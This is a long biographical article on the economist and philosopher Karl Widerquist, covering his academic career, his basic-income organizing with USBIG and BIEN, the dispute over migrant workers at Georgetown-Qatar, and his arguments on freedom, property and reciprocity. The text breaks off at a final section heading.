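# Karl Widerquist: career, organizing and writing on basic income

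## Education and academic career

Karl Widerquist (born February 7, 1965) is an American economist and political philosopher who teaches at Georgetown University's campus in Qatar. He is best known for his scholarship and organizing on basic income. He helped found the U.S. Basic Income Guarantee Network (USBIG) in 1999 and later co-chaired the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), the movement's international association. He holds a doctorate in economics and a second in political theory, which he pursued because he had decided that social justice interested him more than economics did.

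A basic income (also universal basic income, or UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test or work requirement. Taiwan has come close to this. Its government sent every resident NT$6,000 in cash in 2023 and NT$10,000 in 2025, but each payment was a one-off. In *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent*, Prochazka (2026) argues that Taiwan still lacks a permanent income floor.

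A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and withdraws the payment gradually as they earn more. For example, if the full payment is $10,000 a year and the government takes back 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no earnings gets $10,000, someone who earns $8,000 gets $6,000, and someone who earns $20,000 gets nothing. Under a basic income of $10,000 with a 50 percent tax on all earnings, the person who earns $8,000 receives $10,000 and pays $4,000 in tax, so they also end up $6,000 ahead. But under the basic income everyone gets a check, including the person who earns $20,000 and pays the full $10,000 back in tax.

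Basic income guarantee (BIG) is the umbrella term for both. In *The Problem of Property* (2023), Widerquist defines it as an unconditional floor below which nobody's income can fall for any reason. He prefers the universal version but adds that none of the book's arguments depend on it. People in the movement disagree about what counts as basic income. Widerquist explained in *The Debate Over the Definition of Basic Income* (2024) that they disagree only about whether a grant with an income test qualifies, and broadly agree that a grant with a test of wealth or earning ability does not.

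### From Friedman to a first doctorate

Widerquist first encountered the idea of basic income, in the form of a negative income tax, on February 7, 1980, his fifteenth birthday, while watching an episode of *Free to Choose*, the television series by the free-market economist Milton Friedman. In *The Fall and Rise of the Basic Income Movement*, Widerquist (2020) admits to being "a little embarrassed" that he discovered the idea this way, since he disagrees with Milton and Rose Friedman about so much else. Friedman presented the negative income tax mostly as a way to simplify welfare. In the preface to his main book on freedom, *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, Widerquist (2013) recalls that over the following years he came to see the idea as the centerpiece of a just society.

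All of this rests on his own memory. The profile that BIEN published while he was its co-chair is careful enough to write that he "claims" to have supported the idea since 1980, and a report by Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center on a 2019 debate simply repeats the story. There's no particular reason to doubt it, but it is easy to read too much into it. His first article on the subject came out in 1999, nineteen years after the broadcast, and for part of that time his politics were some way from where they ended up. He grew up in Cassopolis, Michigan, in a family of liberal Christians who talked politics at the dinner table; at college he voted Libertarian. (Friedman's proposal would not have looked out of place to a Libertarian voter.)

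Widerquist earned a BA in economics at the University of Michigan in 1987, then began graduate study at the City University of New York while playing bass in indie bands. His *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a research assistantship at the National Bureau of Economic Research from 1990 to 1992 and several years of part-time teaching at Hunter College, Staten Island College and New York University.

Widerquist completed his doctorate in 1996 under the economist Sali Neftci. His CV lists the dissertation as *A Voting Paradox and the Budget Deficit*. On the title page of *A Voting Paradox and the Deficit*, Widerquist (1996) promises to explain "why a legislature full of stubborn conservatives would run a deficit". The puzzle came out of a class he taught at Hunter in the fall of 1992. Polls showed that most voters wanted a balanced budget and that most also opposed every specific plan to balance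 it. The usual conclusion was that voters are irrational or greedy. Widerquist thought the situation might be to blame instead, and built a model in which everybody is rational and wants a balanced budget, but a deficit can still happen.

His example has three citizens and three public projects that cost $1 each. All three citizens agree that the government should tax $2 and spend $2, but they disagree about which two projects to buy.

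| Proposal | Moe | Larry | Curly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes of $2 | yes | yes | yes | passes 3–0 |
| Parks ($1) | yes | yes | no | passes 2–1 |
| Highways ($1) | yes | no | yes | passes 2–1 |
| Railroads ($1) | no | yes | yes | passes 2–1 |

Each voter has supported exactly $2 of spending, but the majority has approved $3. This problem is related to Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, which concerns the conditions under which majority voting cannot give consistent answers.

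The three could still avoid a deficit by compromising, either by dropping a project or by paying $3 in tax. In the second half of the argument, Widerquist explains why their representatives might not. Voters see how a representative voted and the final budget, but not which other bargains were possible. A representative who gives up the railroad to balance the budget therefore looks much like one who never cared about it, so it can be safer to fight for the constituents' ideal budget and lose. Earlier models, such as the one by Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, had already traced deficits to disagreement over what to spend money on, but in those models the current government runs up debt on purpose to constrain its successors, whereas in Widerquist's nobody wants the deficit.

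He was modest about remedies. A balanced-budget amendment would block deficits that people do want, earmarked taxes would push spending above what the majority prefers, and a unanimity rule would push it below. A two-thirds rule wouldn't help Moe, Larry and Curly, the voters in his example, because every project there already gets two thirds of the vote. The dissertation is theoretical and under sixty pages long, and it shows how deficits could arise this way but not how often they do.

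Widerquist returned to the idea of basic income in the mid-1990s, during weekly breakfasts with Michael A. Lewis and Pam Donovan, two friends who were also writing theses. They met to discuss their progress but often ended up talking about politics, and one day they found that an unconditional basic income was the only thing all three could agree on. He and Lewis wrote a paper on it that took about ten years to reach print. By then Widerquist had published other work on the idea, starting with the 1999 article "Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income".

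His paid work was still in economics. From June 1997 to August 2000 he was a resident research associate at the Levy Economics Institute of Bard College, in upstate New York. In a working paper from that post, *The Public Commodities Problem* (2000), he builds on his dissertation, arguing that a theory of public spending has to start from disagreement about its goals because one person's public good is another's public bad. He then worked as a budget analyst for the Educational Priorities Panel, a New York school-funding group, until June 2002.

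That year he and Lewis also published a textbook, *Economics for Social Workers*, with Columbia University Press. It applies economic theory to social policy and the human services for readers who will work with welfare programs and may never have taken an economics course. The CV lists a second edition under contract or in progress with Oxford University Press.

### The move to philosophy

From February to August 2001, in the middle of the budget job, Widerquist held a fellowship at the Chaire Hoover, a center for economic and social ethics at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. There he worked with the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who had done more than anyone to make basic income a subject for academic political theory. Widerquist describes him as an influential mentor. He had by then read plenty of impressive writing on basic income, but none of it quite gave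 his own reasons for thinking it important. He concluded that he needed to go back to graduate school to work on those reasons full time. In the 2013 preface, he concedes that a second doctorate "still feels like a crazy idea".

He started at Lady Margaret Hall, Oxford, in October 2002. The political theorist Stuart White supervised him, with Dan McDermott as substitute. His examiners were G. A. Cohen for Oxford and Michael Otsuka from outside. They were a demanding panel for a thesis on freedom and property, since each had written a book on self-ownership. The thesis, *Property and the Power to Say No* (Widerquist 2006), argues that a free person needs some unconditional access to property and that a basic income is one way to provide it. It includes a section on White in a chapter titled "If You're an Egalitarian, Why Do You Want to Boss the Poor Around?" The thesis later grew into two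 books, the one on freedom in 2013 and *The Problem of Property* in 2023.

Sources differ on when he received the degree. The thesis's title page is dated April 2006, the *Karl Widerquist* page from Tulane University's Murphy Institute gives June 2006, and his own CV gives January 2007. Oxford's record of *Property and the power to say no* gives only the year 2006. The dates probably mark different events, since an Oxford candidate submits the thesis, defends it before the examiners, and then receives the degree at a ceremony that can be months later. If so, he submitted in April, passed by June and graduated formally in January, but the Oxford record has no conferral date to confirm this.

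He was then a faculty fellow at the Murphy Institute from September 2006 to July 2007, and taught politics at the University of Reading until August 2009. BIEN's profile lists his title at Reading as "Visiting Professor", but his CV lists it as "Visiting Lecturer", which is more likely to be right. In 2009 he joined Georgetown University in Qatar as an associate professor, and he became a full professor there in 2018. From January to June 2022 he was a guest professor at the University of Freiburg in Germany, which has an institute for basic income research.

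Widerquist is Professor of Philosophy at Georgetown-Qatar, according to his *Short biography* (current as of April 2026) and the Qatar Foundation's *Dr. Karl Widerquist* page. The biography lists his current project as a book of debate on basic income with Lucas Stanczyk.

### The dispute over workers in Qatar

Widerquist's central claim is that people with no alternative to working for others are unfree, which makes Qatar an awkward place for him to teach. He acknowledges this in *The Problem of Property*. In the acknowledgements, signed in Doha in August 2022, he thanks the more than 100 migrant laborers who keep the campus running, says they are badly exploited, and hopes that Georgetown will be ready to close the campus unless their treatment changes.

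He made the case at length in February 2024 with Ian Almond, a professor of literature on the same campus. Texas A&M had just announced that it would close its Qatar branch, one of six American campuses in Doha's Education City. In *Why do US universities tolerate debt bondage on their Qatar campuses?*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, Widerquist and Almond (2024) described how the system works. Staffing companies under contract to the Qatari government recruit cleaners, guards and kitchen staff abroad. The recruits borrow more than $1,000 to pay the companies' fees, then spend months or years working off the debt, often sixty hours a week, on wages of $300 to $500 a month. They can legally quit and go home, but almost none can afford the flight.

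According to the article, professors and administrators earn upwards of fifty times what the workers do. The gap is enormous by any of the article's figures, but fifty looks high against the others. The professors' pay it gives, upwards of $10,000 a month, is twenty to thirty-three times the workers' wage, so fifty holds only for the better-paid.

Widerquist and Almond wrote that Georgetown had pressed for better conditions since 2005 and had shown more concern than any other Western institution they knew of in Qatar. But they argued that this pressure hadn't ended the debts or produced a lasting raise, because the staffing companies could keep whatever was meant for the workers. They wanted Georgetown to sign its next ten-year contract only if Qatar gave the university the money that now goes to those companies, so that Georgetown could employ the workers directly. If Qatar refused, the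 campus would close and both authors would lose what they called highly attractive jobs.

None of the six universities appears to have answered the article publicly. Georgetown had stated its position earlier in the same dispute, which Almond began with a letter to the provost, Robert Groves, in November 2017. Groves (2018) acknowledged "challenges ahead" in a student paper, the *Georgetown Voice*, and committed the university to continued improvement. In a letter in another student paper, *The Hoya*, the university said it held all its contractors to the Qatar Foundation's standards for migrant workers. A spokesperson told *The Hoya* that 23 of the 26 formal complaints in the previous year had been resolved to the worker's satisfaction. The director of a student-run literacy program for the workers told the paper that many of them liked working there and were treated well inside the building,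 though she objected to their hours and housing. Georgetown gave much the same answer about standards when it declined a survey by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which approached 19 institutions with campuses in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and got no completed questionnaires.

The foundation's standards already forbid recruitment fees, so citing them in defense doesn't answer Widerquist and Almond's report that workers still arrive in debt. If that report is right, the issue is enforcement. The university surveyed its workers' conditions but withheld the results, citing interviewees' confidentiality, so outsiders can't use them to check either account.

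The article doesn't seem to have hurt its authors' standing on campus. *The Growing Movement for Universal Basic Income*, from Georgetown University in Qatar, describes a launch event there for Widerquist's next book in September 2024, seven months after the article, where Almond was one of the speakers.

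## Organizing the basic income movement

In December 1999 Widerquist had breakfast at the Kiev, a diner in New York, with four other academics. Michael Lewis and Pamela Donovan were his friends from graduate school. The other two were the sociologist Fred Block of the University of California, Davis, and the economist Charles M. A. Clark of St. John's University. He knew them through BIEN, which was still a European network with no American counterpart. Nobody had brought an agenda, but by the end of the meal they had decided to start a network and Widerquist had volunteered to write its newsletter, according to his account in *Ten Years of the U.S. Basic Income Guarantee Network* (Widerquist 2010).

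They called it USBIG because the umbrella term covered every version of the idea, the acronym was nice, and the web address was available. Its one goal was to get more people in the United States discussing the idea.

The newsletter started with about 30 readers, including the five founders, and had nearly 1,000 by 2010. Widerquist had worried that there wouldn't be enough news to fill it. The July–August 2003 issue from USBIG (2003) reports that the Irish prime minister thought basic income workable and that Belgium's pro-basic-income parties had done badly at the polls. Most of its news came from BIEN, so in those years the newsletter largely relayed European news to Americans who had little of their own.

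USBIG ran a small seminar series in New York in 2000 and held its first yearly conference in 2002. The early conferences were part of the annual meeting of the Eastern Economic Association, though USBIG chose its own program and took papers from any discipline. According to his CV, Widerquist helped organize six of them between 2003 and 2011. In 2008 he handed the network over to Michael Howard, a philosopher at the University of Maine, who ran it until 2022. In his farewell note for USBIG, Howard recalls that it incorporated in 2017 and began holding its American conferences independently that year. By the time he left, newer American groups had tens of thousands of members and were lobbying and running experiments, while USBIG remained an all-volunteer group centered on its conference.

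### A bill in Congress

USBIG's only attempt at legislation began at its first conference, where the sociologist Stanley Aronowitz told the audience that they needed a bill to rally around. Al Sheahen, a member of the network's committee, took up the job and recorded it month by month in *The Rise and Fall of a Basic Income Guarantee Bill* (2008). In June 2004 he casually asked Bob Filner, a Democratic congressman from California, whether he would introduce such a bill. Filner agreed, so USBIG had to write a proposal.

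Widerquist proposed replacing the standard deduction and personal exemption with a refundable tax credit. A deduction reduces taxable income, so it is worth nothing to someone with no income, whereas a refundable credit reduces the tax itself and the government pays out any amount left over. He and Sheahen settled on $2,000 a year for each adult and $1,000 for each child. In Sheahen's example, a single person earning $10,000 paid $180 in income tax under the existing rules. Under the proposal, that person would owe about $1,140 before the credit and receive about $860 after it. Someone with no income would get the full $2,000.

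The credit had no work requirement or income test, but taxpayers who itemized their deductions couldn't claim it. It was about a fifth of the roughly $10,000 per adult that Sheahen considered a full basic income. He and Widerquist saw it as a modest first step that Congress might accept because refundable credits already existed for low-paid workers and parents.

Filner's office wanted a Republican co-sponsor. USBIG volunteers contacted 22 Republican legislators in 2005, but none signed on. Filner introduced H.R. 5257 without a Republican co-sponsor on May 2, 2006. The Congressional Record's *Public Bills and Resolutions* (2006) lists him as the only sponsor at introduction and shows that the bill was referred to the House Committee on Ways and Means. In his statement that day, *A Tax Cut for the Rest of Us!*, Filner (2006) presented the credit as help for poor people whom the Bush tax cuts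 had overlooked.

The bill never got past that referral, which is still the last action listed in Legilist's bill tracker. Its one co-sponsor was Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois. Two California Democrats hinted that they would join, then told Sheahen they didn't want to be only the second co-sponsor. Citizens for Tax Justice, a research group, estimated the cost at $186 billion a year, which even sympathetic congressional aides thought was too much. Filner was willing to try again in 2007, but new House rules required an official cost estimate and a way to pay for the bill. By June 2008 the estimate still hadn't arrived, and Sheahen had concluded that USBIG was not set up to lobby.

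Widerquist's CV describes the bill as "based entirely on" his 2004 paper with Sheahen. That seems fair in substance, since the mechanism and amounts match, though congressional lawyers drafted the text and sent the two men twelve technical questions in the process. Sheahen's description of it as the first-ever basic income guarantee bill is harder to defend because, by Widerquist's account, the House passed a watered-down negative income tax in 1971.

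### At the head of BIEN

Widerquist joined BIEN's executive committee in 2004, the year the network changed "European" to "Earth" in its name. He almost certainly became co-chair in October 2010, although his profile on BIEN's website gives both that date and 2008. The same profile describes him as an ordinary committee member until 2010, and when he stepped down in 2017, BIEN announced that he had been co-chair since 2010. The 2008 date may be a mix-up with the year he gave up the USBIG chair. His first co-chair was Ingrid van Niekerk. Louise Haagh, who teaches politics at the University of York, succeeded her in 2014.

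Widerquist stepped down to write an introductory book on basic income, which MIT Press had asked him for, and to work on other projects already under way, including *The Prehistory of Private Property*. In May 2017 he moved to the new post of vice-chair, which he held until August 2018. When he moved, Haagh became the first person to lead the network alone in its 31 years, according to BIEN (2017).

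BIEN, which Widerquist had been co-chairing, was in poor administrative shape. In 2016 it invited Malcolm Torry, who directed a British basic income group, to join its executive committee. Torry looked into its affairs and at first refused. *How basic income became impossible to ignore* (2026) reports that he found the bank had closed BIEN's account, the constitution was "chaotic", and BIEN had incurred a fine for breaking Belgian tax law. This is Torry's own recollection, and he went on to fix the problems, but BIEN published it in its own history. Some of the problems may have predated Widerquist's time as co-chair.

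According to Widerquist's profile, he and Haagh chartered BIEN as a non-profit in 2016. But BIEN's history credits Torry with its registration as a British charity on February 8, 2018, when Widerquist was vice-chair. The profile may be referring to an earlier step.

BIEN still grew, recognizing six new affiliates at its July 2016 congress in Seoul, including networks in India, China and Taiwan. Members rejected a rule requiring a congress every year but then approved congresses for both 2017 and 2018, and the congress became annual in practice.

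### The journal, the news service and the books

Widerquist and the political theorist Jurgen De Wispelaere founded *Basic Income Studies*, the first academic journal devoted entirely to basic income, which published its first issue in May 2006. Widerquist remained an editor until the end of 2011. That year, he and the political scientist Yannick Vanderborght started Basic Income News, BIEN's news website. Widerquist was its main writer until 2014 or 2015 (his profile and CV give different years), and by his own count he wrote more than 500 short articles for it.

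He has also edited Palgrave Macmillan's book series *Exploring the Basic Income Guarantee* since 2008, and he co-edited two general collections. *The Ethics and Economics of the Basic Income Guarantee* (2005), edited with Lewis and Steven Pressman, grew partly out of papers from the first two USBIG conferences. It includes a retrospective discussion with researchers who had worked on the negative income tax experiments of the 1970s. *Basic Income: An Anthology of Contemporary Research* (2013), edited with Vanderborght, De Wispelaere and José Noguera, has 563 pages and covers freedom, reciprocity, feminism, economics and politics. Widerquist wrote or co-wrote nine of its pieces.

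These outlets gave a scattered group of researchers somewhere to publish, but the group is small. Haagh and Howard, who succeeded Widerquist at BIEN and USBIG, now edit the journal he co-founded, and it has published several of his articles, including his cost estimates. Peer review there may be friendlier to basic income than at a general economics journal, though that doesn't make the work wrong. The journal does publish disagreement within the movement. Its December 2024 issue carried both Widerquist's case for keeping BIEN's definition of basic income and Annie Miller's case for changing it.

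### The dispute over the definition

BIEN's present definition of basic income dates from its Seoul congress. *Amendment and Motions on definition of BI* (2016) lists five characteristics: periodic, cash, individual, universal and unconditional. Some members in Seoul wanted the definition to include a minimum amount, so that governments couldn't pass off a token payment as a basic income. Others feared that a minimum would exclude small payments that might grow. The assembly left the amount out and passed a separate resolution in which a majority supported a payment high enough, together with social services, to help eliminate material poverty.

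In his 2024 article on the definition, Widerquist divides the continuing argument into two questions. Must the payment be uniform, in the sense that rich and poor alike receive it? And must it be enough to live on? Combining the answers gives four kinds of grant, which he suggests naming as follows:

| | Uniform | Income-tested |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough to live on** | full basic income | full guaranteed income |
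| **Not enough to live on** | partial basic income | partial guaranteed income |

People also need words for each row, each column and the whole table, which makes nine concepts in all. Whichever concept is called "basic income", the other eight need names that their supporters will use.

Widerquist argues against defining basic income as a grant large enough to live on, although his own theory of freedom calls for one that size. Alaska's yearly dividend and the payments tested in Namibia, India and Kenya all fall short of a living income, yet advocates rely on them as evidence and would go on calling them basic incomes. A minimum would also be hard to apply, because the cost of living varies by neighborhood and people might not know whether a grant had qualified until the inflation figures came out.

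He compares the problem to the use of the word "professor". Strictly speaking, only academics of the top rank are professors, but people use the word for everyone who teaches at a university. They therefore have to say "full professor" when they mean the top rank, and this reinforces the loose usage. He expects people would likewise keep saying "full basic income" whatever BIEN decided.

The economist Toru Yamamori makes the best historical argument against Widerquist's view. He found that the people who coined and popularized the term "basic income" meant "basic" as in basic needs. Widerquist admits that this surprised him, but replies that common usage dropped that meaning long ago. Yamamori's title asks whether a penny a month is a basic income, and Widerquist answers that it possibly is, and that it is "a very bad basic income plan".

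He seems right that a minimum would be hard to enforce. But the members in Seoul who wanted one were worried about what politicians could get away with calling a basic income. Saying "it isn't a basic income" is a stronger reply to a misleading headline than saying "it's a bad plan".

His point about usage also counts against the part of the definition he wants to keep. In Canada, many campaigners already use "basic income" for income-tested grants, and BIEN can't stop them. Widerquist accepts this, so he wants the rival groups to meet and agree on terms. He sees hope in the United States, where supporters of income-tested grants increasingly call them "guaranteed income". That leaves no standard term that covers both policies. USBIG has promoted "basic income guarantee" for this purpose since 1999, but he concedes that it has had limited success.

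Miller (2024), in *The Case for a Revision of BIEN's Definition of Basic Income*, wants to add the word "uniform" to the definition, but in a broader sense than Widerquist's. She worries that a government could pay less, or nothing, to groups it disfavors and still claim to have a basic income. Widerquist objects that her wording would also rule out a scheme that paid more to people who are blind or deaf. He would rather leave discrimination to equal-protection law, which offers little protection in countries where it is weak.

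Miller would also replace "work requirement" with "behavioural requirement", partly so that the definition seems less male-oriented. This change is less contentious, because Widerquist's own explanation of "unconditional" already excludes all behavioral conditions, such as attending classes or accepting counseling.

BIEN has been slow to settle any of this. In 2019 it set up a working group to clarify the definition, with Miller and Yamamori as leading members. The group's interim report lists proposals to add "high enough" and "human right" as well as Miller's changes. According to the minutes in BIEN (2024), Miller suggested at that year's general assembly that proposals would be ready for a vote within about a year. But BIEN's August 2026 history still gives the Seoul wording as the current definition. BIEN's executive committee (2026) has been more willing to relax the membership rules.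 In June 2026 it proposed admitting organizations for which basic income is a central aim, while the existing rule requires it to be their only aim.

### Three waves of support

In *The Deep and Enduring History of Universal Basic Income* (2024), Widerquist divides the movement's history into three waves. He dates the first to 1910–1940, when writers and economists, mostly in Britain, proposed versions of the idea under different names and often without knowing of one another. It faded as governments built welfare states with conditional benefits. The second came in the 1960s and 1970s, when American welfare-rights activists, futurists worried about computers, and economists such as Friedman took up a guaranteed income. It ended when politicians such as Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher turned public debate toward cutting welfare. The third began in the early 2010s, and he claims that support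 "has increased every year since then".

Early in that third wave, in late 2011 and early 2012, Widerquist and the other volunteers at Basic Income News noticed a jump in press coverage. Switzerland held a national referendum on basic income in June 2016 (he misdates it to 2015). The proposal lost, but more than half a million people, 23.1 percent of voters, voted for it. Andrew Yang then promoted the idea in seven televised debates during his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination.

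Widerquist offers no yearly measure of support that would show growth in every year. There were also clear setbacks. A new government in Ontario canceled a three-year pilot early and ended payments by March 2019. During the pandemic, cash transfers reached about 1.4 billion people, but according to BIEN's own history, most of these transfers were not basic income because they were one-off, means-tested or paid to households.

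Support in Congress allows a rough comparison over a longer period. Filner's 2006 bill attracted two names. The Guaranteed Income Pilot Program Act of 2025 has at least eleven, though it would only study a guaranteed income, whereas Filner's bill would have paid a small one to most taxpayers. Neither comes close to the House majority of 1971. In 2012, Widerquist and Sheahen judged in *The Basic Income Guarantee in the United States* that the idea was further from the political mainstream than it had been in the 1970s. The third wave is by far the broadest geographically. In 2025 and 2026, 62 of BIEN's affiliates and partners in 32 countries endorsed its submissions to the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty. But the third wave has not yet got as far in the US Congress as the second did.

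In 2010 Widerquist regarded Alaska's dividend as the world's only basic income guarantee, and he hoped to report on a second within ten years. The closest match came in November 2025, when the Marshall Islands began paying each resident citizen about $200 per quarter, with a commitment to continue for two decades. More than 33,000 people registered for the first payment. By March 2026 enrollment had passed 41,000, and because the yearly budget was fixed, the payment fell to about $160.

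## Freedom, property and the case for basic income

Widerquist opens his Oxford thesis with a story about a casino. A student driving home to Nevada stops at the Small Casino, which stands alone in open country. The odds favor the House, but everyone inside chose to come, and anyone who dislikes the games can drive on. The casino grows each year. After twenty years it covers the whole state, and the student can't eat or sleep there without first working for one of its houses. The games are no more crooked than before, but the student can no longer go elsewhere to avoid them.

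A group of philosophers then leads a revolution and turns the place into the Big Cooperative, which tries to share its income fairly. But the Cooperative still owns everything, so anyone who dislikes its goals must serve them or starve. Widerquist aims this half of the story at egalitarians, who he thinks have worried a great deal about whether the poor get fair terms but too little about whether the poor can refuse them.

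### The power to say no

Widerquist's argument starts with how property rights affect people who don't hold them. A title to a field lets its owner use it and obliges everyone else to keep off. Where open land is plentiful, that duty is a small burden. But most people are now born after governments and private owners have claimed all the land, so they have to keep off it without having agreed to do so or received anything in return.

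They also need resources to live, so they have to make themselves useful to someone who has some. Widerquist argues that this applies even to someone who never serves a rich customer. In his example, a destitute man named Joe finds a rag in a trash can, shines shoes for minimum-wage workers and ends up with hundreds of employees. Joe's customers could pay him only because they had served people with property, and when he wants a house he will have to buy it from an owner.

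Most workers can at least choose among employers. Widerquist thinks this choice makes their work better but not voluntary. In *A Dilemma for Libertarianism* (2009), he imagines a slave owner who leaves a slave to his ten sons and lets her choose which of them to work for. Competition among the brothers will probably improve her life, but she is still a slave.

Widerquist defines a free person as someone with the effective power to accept or refuse active cooperation with other willing people. He calls this "effective control self-ownership" (ECSO freedom), or "freedom as the power to say no". Self-ownership usually includes both control over one's body and labor and a right to the income they earn, but his concept includes only the control. The control must be effective because a starving worker has a legal right to refuse a job but can't in practice use it. The definition covers only active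 cooperation because people can't all have the power to refuse to keep out of one another's way. A law that keeps Ann off Bob's vegetable plot doesn't make her unfree, provided she has enough of her own to live on.

Widerquist calls this a theory of status freedom, which concerns the difference between a free person and a slave or prisoner. Freedom can also be a matter of degree. A lower speed limit, for example, slightly reduces a driver's freedom, but she is still a free person. He thinks governments should first protect people's status as free people.

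People can refuse only if they will have enough to live on either way. So the support has to be unconditional and cover basic needs. Land or goods could provide this in principle, but Widerquist thinks cash works best in a modern market economy. The power to refuse also matters outside paid work, for instance to a parent whose spouse controls the family's money.

The argument works better for able-bodied adults with the right knowledge, who Widerquist says could meet their own needs if others left them enough resources and didn't interfere. Someone too disabled to farm would starve even with forty acres, so her claim to an income needs some further principle. He sets such cases aside early in the thesis. He allows that an emergency could justify compulsory work if the duty fell on everyone equally and interfered with them as little as possible, and if whoever imposed it tried to end the emergency.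 He complains that people who want a permanent work obligation assume an emergency that never ends.

### Justice as the pursuit of accord

*Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* develops this argument about status. *The Problem of Property* addresses the thesis's other main question, how anyone could come to own natural resources in the first place.

John Locke argued that the first person to work a piece of land may own it, as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others. Widerquist thinks this justifies ownership only where land is so abundant that nobody loses by it. Once land is scarce, he thinks, the fact that someone worked it first doesn't explain why others should have to keep off.

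He concludes that ownership needs agreement. Unanimous agreement would be best, but it won't happen because new people keep being born, somebody always objects, and people who agreed can change their minds. The second-best approach is to seek the widest agreement possible and keep the burden on everyone else as small as possible, a theory he calls "justice as the pursuit of accord". In practice, owners would pay taxes as part of the price of owning things, and the government would pay the money out to everyone as compensation for the duty to keep off other people's property.

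The thesis therefore sets two minimum levels for a basic income. It must cover basic needs, so that people can refuse to serve others, and it must be large enough to give the people with the least property a reason to accept other people's property. Widerquist would set the income at whichever level is higher.

Widerquist's mentor Philippe Van Parijs makes a different case, defending basic income as a way to maximize "real freedom", the freedom to do whatever one might want. Money helps people do what they might want, so Van Parijs favors the highest basic income an economy can sustain. Widerquist (2011), in *Why we demand an unconditional basic income*, objects that roads, public services and guaranteed jobs also help people do what they might want. He argues that nobody knows how to add these freedoms up, so maximizing real freedom might favor a conditional welfare state with good infrastructure.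 The highest sustainable payment might also be too small to live on.

Widerquist avoids the adding-up problem by picking out one freedom as essential, but he then has to say how much is enough to secure it, and he admits that there is no precise cutoff. He also has to accept a harder conclusion. If an economy can't sustain an income that covers basic needs, he has to say that people are still unfree, whereas Van Parijs can consider it just to pay whatever income the economy does sustain.

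His view is closer to left-libertarianism, whose supporters hold that people own themselves and have equal claims to natural resources. Many of them conclude that everyone should get an equal share of the resources' market value. If that share were $4,000 a year and basic needs cost $12,000, these left-libertarians could accept a payment of $4,000, but Widerquist could not, because it wouldn't cover basic needs. BIEN's profile of him also calls his theory "indepentarianism", which distinguishes it from left-libertarianism.

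He has also used his own finances as an example, in *I Have a Basic Income* (2010) and the 2017 essay "My Own Private Basic Income". Within about eight months, he had saved and invested enough to give himself a small private income. He wrote that this was easy for anyone who got his lucky breaks, and he used the example to show how far luck decides people's fortunes and how well the law treats property owners. The 2010 piece dates from his first academic year at Georgetown-Qatar, so a new salary may have been one of the breaks. In the terms of his casino story, he had won at the Big Casino and joined the House, but he had to play first, and a basic income would spare people from having to play.

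### The reciprocity objection

Stuart White, who supervised the thesis, is a leading defender of the principle behind the most common moral objection to basic income. His *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income* (2006) describes the objection as a complaint that people could live off their fellow citizens' labor without contributing anything productive. The objection doesn't depend on a puritan view of work. A cleaner who gets up at five and pays tax on her wages may have nothing against surfing, yet still object when some of that tax goes to a healthy neighbor who chooses to surf instead of contributing.

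This complaint is not especially conservative, either. White argues in *Three Questions* that egalitarians should embrace reciprocity. He thinks reciprocity was behind much of Marx's anger at capitalist exploitation, and that socialists such as R. H. Tawney relied on it when they attacked "functionless property".

Van Parijs replies that a liberal state should be neutral between people who prefer work and people who prefer leisure. Widerquist thinks this misses the point, because the objection is about who has earned the resources, and "society should not be neutral between thieves and non-thieves". John Danaher, in a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that Van Parijs has another reply, based on unequal access to external resources. Widerquist overlooks this reply, although it is close to his own.

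Widerquist first replied in *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income* (1999). He begins with the rule that whoever doesn't work won't eat, quoting versions from St. Paul, Captain John Smith at Jamestown and the Soviet constitution of 1918. If this is a rule of reciprocity, he argues, it has to apply to everyone, and people with enough assets already eat without working. A guaranteed income would give everybody that option, so nobody who used it would have a special privilege. In the 1998 working paper that preceded the article, he also argues that a basic income would raise wages, which would offset at least part of what middle-class workers paid in tax.

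This is a good reply to anyone who demands work from the poor but not the rich. It is weaker against White, because a government can apply the rule consistently by excusing either everyone or nobody from work. Tawney's complaint about functionless property suggests excusing nobody.

Widerquist therefore also needs a reason to think that society owes the surfer something, and he offered one in 2011. Our ancestors could hunt and gather without anyone's permission, but the surfer can't because other people have claimed the land. He respects their claims, and they give him nothing for it. On this view, the owners are the ones who currently fail to reciprocate, and a basic income is what they owe him.

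The Dutch philosopher Gijs van Donselaar has attacked this move. He accepts that people have an equal right to use resources, but denies that they have a right to income from resources they have no independent interest in using. His examples feature two characters called Crazy and Lazy. Suppose they share a ten-acre island. Crazy wants to farm all ten acres and Lazy wants only two, but each gets five, and Lazy rents his three spare acres to Crazy for part of the crop. Alone on the island, Crazy could farm all of it without paying rent, while Lazy would have his two acres but no rental income. Sharing the island therefore leaves Lazy better off and Crazy worse off than each would be alone, which is how van Donselaar defines exploitation.

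Widerquist (2006), in *Who Exploits Who?*, replies that people can have an interest in land without wanting to work it. If Lazy likes his spare acres as woodland, he loses something when Crazy plows them, and the rent makes up for it. Widerquist also objects that most of van Donselaar's conclusions depend on two-person examples, and argues that a work requirement can itself cause exploitation. If Crazy controls all ten acres on the island and Lazy can eat only by working for him, Crazy may be better off than he would be alone and Lazy worse off, which would make Crazy the exploiter by van Donselaar's own definition.

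Van Donselaar's *In Company of the Funny Sunny Surfer off Malibu* (2015), a response to Michael Howard, maintains that Howard and many other defenders of basic income have failed to show that the full-time surfer isn't an exploiter.

I think of the two sides' points, Widerquist's about the work requirement is the stronger.

It is hard to call a system reciprocal when it takes away people's means of supporting themselves and then makes them work for whoever owns those means. But Widerquist hasn't fully justified the payment. People with direct access to land still have to work it, whereas a basic income buys food that someone else has worked to produce. He can say that the farmer is using land the surfer gave up, which justifies a payment up to the value of that land. If basic needs cost more than that, the surfer seems to be living partly on other people's labor.

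White, though known as a critic, found three replies to the objection, including one based on inherited assets, powerful when taken together. He added that other reasons of justice might still support attaching conditions to the payment.

### The Queen who owned Britain

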